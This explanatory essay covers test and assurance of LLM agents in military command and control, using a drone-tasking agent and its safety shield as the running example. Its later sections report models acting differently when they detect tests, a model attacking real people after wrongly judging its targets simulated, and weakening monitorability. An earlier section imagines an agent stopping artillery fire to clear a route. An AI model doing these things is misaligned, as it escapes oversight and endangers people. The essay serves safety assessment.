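Testers might try to save work by measuring the agent and the shield separately. If the agent drafted 20 bad routes in 1,000 runs, that would support an error rate below 3%. If the shield blocked all 300 bad routes in a separate test, that would support a miss rate below 1%. The two tests would take 1,300 runs instead of 10,000, although the combined confidence may be only 90%.

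But the 300 bad routes should be ones that the agent drafted. At an error rate of 3%, the agent would need about 10,000 runs to produce that many, and the saving would disappear. Testers can keep the saving by drawing the bad routes themselves, but only if the shield catches the agent's errors as often as it catches theirs.

That is unlikely here, because the agent and the shield use the same map. A competent agent avoids most of the closures on the map, so many of its remaining errors will involve closures the map is missing, which the shield can't catch either. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault defeats both the system and its safeguard. If stale data make the shield miss half of the agent's errors, errors in 1.5% of drafts get through. At 100 drafts a day, that is about ten dangerous taskings a week instead of one a month.

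Even a small share of such errors can dominate the total. Suppose stale data cause only a tenth of the agent's errors, and the shield misses half of those and 1% of the rest:

3% × (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.18%

This is six times the planned rate. Even if the shield caught every error not caused by stale data, the figure would fall only to 0.15%, so engineers would do better to improve the map.

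Programs can fail together even when they share no data. Butler and Finelli discuss an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because some inputs are hard for every programmer.

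Testing may not reveal the problem in time. Suppose each version fails about once in 10,000 hours, and two versions fail together about once in 100,000 hours. A year of tests would probably show no joint failures. Testers who then assumed the versions fail independently would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times lower than the true one.

For the tasking agent, the best remedy is to give the shield its own source of information about closures, such as direct reports from the artillery batteries. The shield could also refuse every route when its information is more than a few minutes old, although jamming would then ground the drones. Testers can check either remedy by deliberately delaying or deleting updates and counting the dangerous routes that get through. Richard and colleagues recommend similar fault injection for messages between agents. They also warn that systems built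 on the same underlying model can fail for the same reason, so a second LLM from the same supplier would be a poor choice of reviewer.

### Eight assumptions behind military tests

Statistics describe the system that testers examined, which may differ from the one in the field. To find where the two differ, Richard and colleagues extracted 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly by US, UK and NATO bodies, and interviewed a dozen specialists. They then worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test. They identified eight assumptions in four groups and argue that agents weaken all eight.

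*Specifiability* means that testers can describe in advance what the system may do, which inputs it will receive and what it will connect to. Testers cannot try every case, so they sort cases into classes and sample each class. In one of the paper's examples, an agent proposes to move a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes to move the unit that is screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both proposals reassign a unit, so a tester might put them in the same class and examine only the harmless one. An agent's inputs and connections may also be hard to specify in advance, because it may choose its own sources of information or gain new tools after certification.

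*Stability* means that repeated trials sample the same behaviour, that the system's goal stays fixed, and that evidence remains valid until somebody declares a change. Suppose an agent tracks the ships in an area from one watch to the next, and gives each new officer its earlier inferences along with the observations, without distinguishing between them. Those inferences also affect what the agent does next, so it may come to behave differently from the agent that passed the tests. Nobody is required to test it again, because the software hasn't been changed.

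*Composability* means that tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole. A planning agent might delegate supplies, strikes and reconnaissance to three other agents. Each could return a plan that is sound on its own but assumes different positions for the same forces, and the conflict would appear only when the planning agent combined them. The paper also cites an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs less than 3% of the time when using either of two models alone, but 43% of the time when using both together.

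*Supervisability* means that an operator understands the system and has the authority and time to intervene. If an agent proposes a new allocation of forces whenever a unit's status changes, the officer has the most proposals to review during the heaviest fighting. An officer who approves almost every proposal has in effect handed the decisions to the agent. Richard and colleagues would record how often officers reject proposals and why. They leave open how to prove that supervision works, because that requires experiments with people and a measured baseline for the system's own performance.

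The argument rests mainly on reasoning from how agents work and includes no original tests of agents. Classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. The reasoning is most convincing for memory and new tools, which can change an agent's behaviour while its model and version number stay the same.

Designers can avoid some of the difficulty by giving up features. The tasking agent could start each request with an empty memory, use a fixed list of tools and delegate nothing. It would be less useful, because it would forget that a unit had asked for the same supplies an hour earlier, but its test results would stay valid for longer.

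### Narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim that an agent will behave acceptably in C2. They derive ten narrower claims that testers might support once the methods mature. Most of these depend on limiting the mission, judging complete runs, enforcing rules while the agent operates, or measuring how much its behaviour varies.

Makers of self-driving cars already limit a car's use by declaring the roads, weather and speeds it was designed for. The tasking agent's case could similarly declare one division's airspace, two types of drone and a maximum number of simultaneous closures. Outside those limits, the staff would draft the taskings themselves. War is harder to describe in advance than traffic, and an enemy who learns the limits may try to push the agent beyond them.

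Testers need to judge complete runs because an agent can reach an acceptable result by an unacceptable method. The agent might produce a safe route by asking an artillery battery to stop firing. A tester who looked only at the route, and not at the record of tool calls, would approve it without learning that the agent had interfered with a battle. Several recent methods check such records automatically, for example by testing whether the agent took its steps in a permitted order.

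The shield enforces rules during operation. Because mission goals in ordinary language are too vague for formal proof, Richard and colleagues would prove that the agent stays within limits on what it may do, such as the rule about closed airspace.

Testers give the agent the same request many times, with the same model, tools and starting memory, to measure how much its drafts differ when nothing has changed. Without this baseline, they can mistake random variation for an improvement when they later change the system. The reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

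Some evidence can be collected only once the system is in service. The shield's log is an easy source to collect. If the shield normally blocks 3% of drafts, it will block about 21 in a week with 700 drafts. A week with 42 blocks would be very unlikely to happen by chance, and the staff should find out whether the agent or the battle had changed. To find routes that got through because the map was wrong, the staff would have to compare the drones' actual tracks with the artillery's firing records afterwards, because the log would not identify them.

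Richard and colleagues also suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved system and giving it a sample of live requests. If the copy and the fielded agent start to produce different drafts, accumulated memory is a likely reason. They would give evidence an expiry date, so that approval to field the agent would need regular renewal, and make a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. One of the main unsolved problems, in their view, is how large a change should trigger a new test.

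The agent's error rate could need measuring again with each new model, which could mean every month under the Pentagon's 30-day adoption policy. The proofs about the shield would still hold, but its measured miss rate might not. A better model could make fewer ordinary errors, so a larger share of the remaining errors would come from the stale map, and the shield is more likely to miss those.

### Models that recognise tests

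A model can also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) explains that more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that look planted. The evidence that justified confidence in one model may therefore not be enough for its successor, which may recognize a test setting as artificial when the earlier model did not.

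In November, OpenAI researchers measured the effect by comparing how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real work with Codex, the company's coding agent. In 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

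Surprisingly, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real cases, by 10 to 37 percentage points. How a model interpreted the test seems to explain part of the gap. Models respected warnings 61% of the time when they correctly identified that as the test's purpose, but only 23% of the time when they interpreted it as a test of resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warning as a trick. The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately.

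Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so testers could use the test to choose between two models, but not to predict either model's error rate in the field. Nor could they correct the test results with a safety margin, because the bias can go either way. In Chupilkin's study of decisions about war, telling models that they were being tested made them more restrained.

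The opposite mistake, taking real targets for simulated ones, is more dangerous. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

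Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This advice matters for armed forces because they often rehearse on the same software they use in operations, and a tasking agent that mistook an operation for an exercise might take risks with real aircraft.

Monitoring can make up for some of the weakness of tests, but it also has problems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

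The case for fielding the tasking agent should therefore depend as little as possible on the model behaving well. The proof that the shield blocks routes into mapped closures holds even if the model detects signs of a test. The model's measured error rate is less reliable, because the model may behave differently when it detects those signs. Testers could measure the error rate by having the agent draft taskings for live requests while staff continue to send their own, so that no drone flies the agent's routes. But any simulated reply to the agent's tool calls could still reveal the test.

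### What official rules require

British policy requires assurance throughout a system's life. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) is its main policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a summary in a database of AI policies, lists the directive's principles as human centricity, responsibility, understanding, reliability, and the reduction of bias and harm. The directive also covers quality, safety, security and assurance.

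According to *Principles into Practice*, a teaching tool on military ethics, staff who work with AI must be suitably qualified and experienced, and must understand how a system behaves and what its limits are. An officer who reviews taskings would therefore need to know that the map may be out of date. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for people who build and use these systems. The law firm Burges Salmon summarises its message as continuous management, because risks change over a system's life. This fits the idea that approval should expire.

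American rules are spread across several documents. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests only for weapons, so it would probably not apply to an agent that tasks unarmed drones. The Department of War has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network. Richard and colleagues argue that whether it can keep such a promise depends on the assurance case behind it. They also warn that an integrated system can behave in ways that nobody can trace to one component, citing 2024 guidance from the Pentagon's AI office on testing such systems.

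Under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, engineers rate each hardware hazard by its severity and probability. Because the probability that a software function will fail is so hard to determine, they rate software by the severity of the possible accident and the amount of control the software has, from fully autonomous to no safety role. This rating determines how thoroughly they must analyse and test the software.

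At the standard's most demanding level, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. Analysing an LLM's code would reveal little about its behaviour, which comes from its parameters. Engineers can analyse a shield's code, so the standard gives them a good reason to put the safety function in the shield. The standard also places software in a less demanding category when independent mechanisms protect against each hazard, but it would be hard to argue that a shield is independent if it shares the agent's map.

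NATO's 2021 AI strategy is more general, so it leaves most of the detail to NATO's members. It calls for AI systems to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested and assured within those uses throughout their lives, through NATO or national certification procedures.

In the practices Richard and colleagues reviewed, testers repeat their tests when developers declare a new software release, but they have no established method for reassessing a system whose behaviour has changed while its software has not. Whoever approves the tasking agent would have to write a rule for that case, such as suspending the agent whenever the number of blocked drafts doubles in a week, until somebody has explained the increase.
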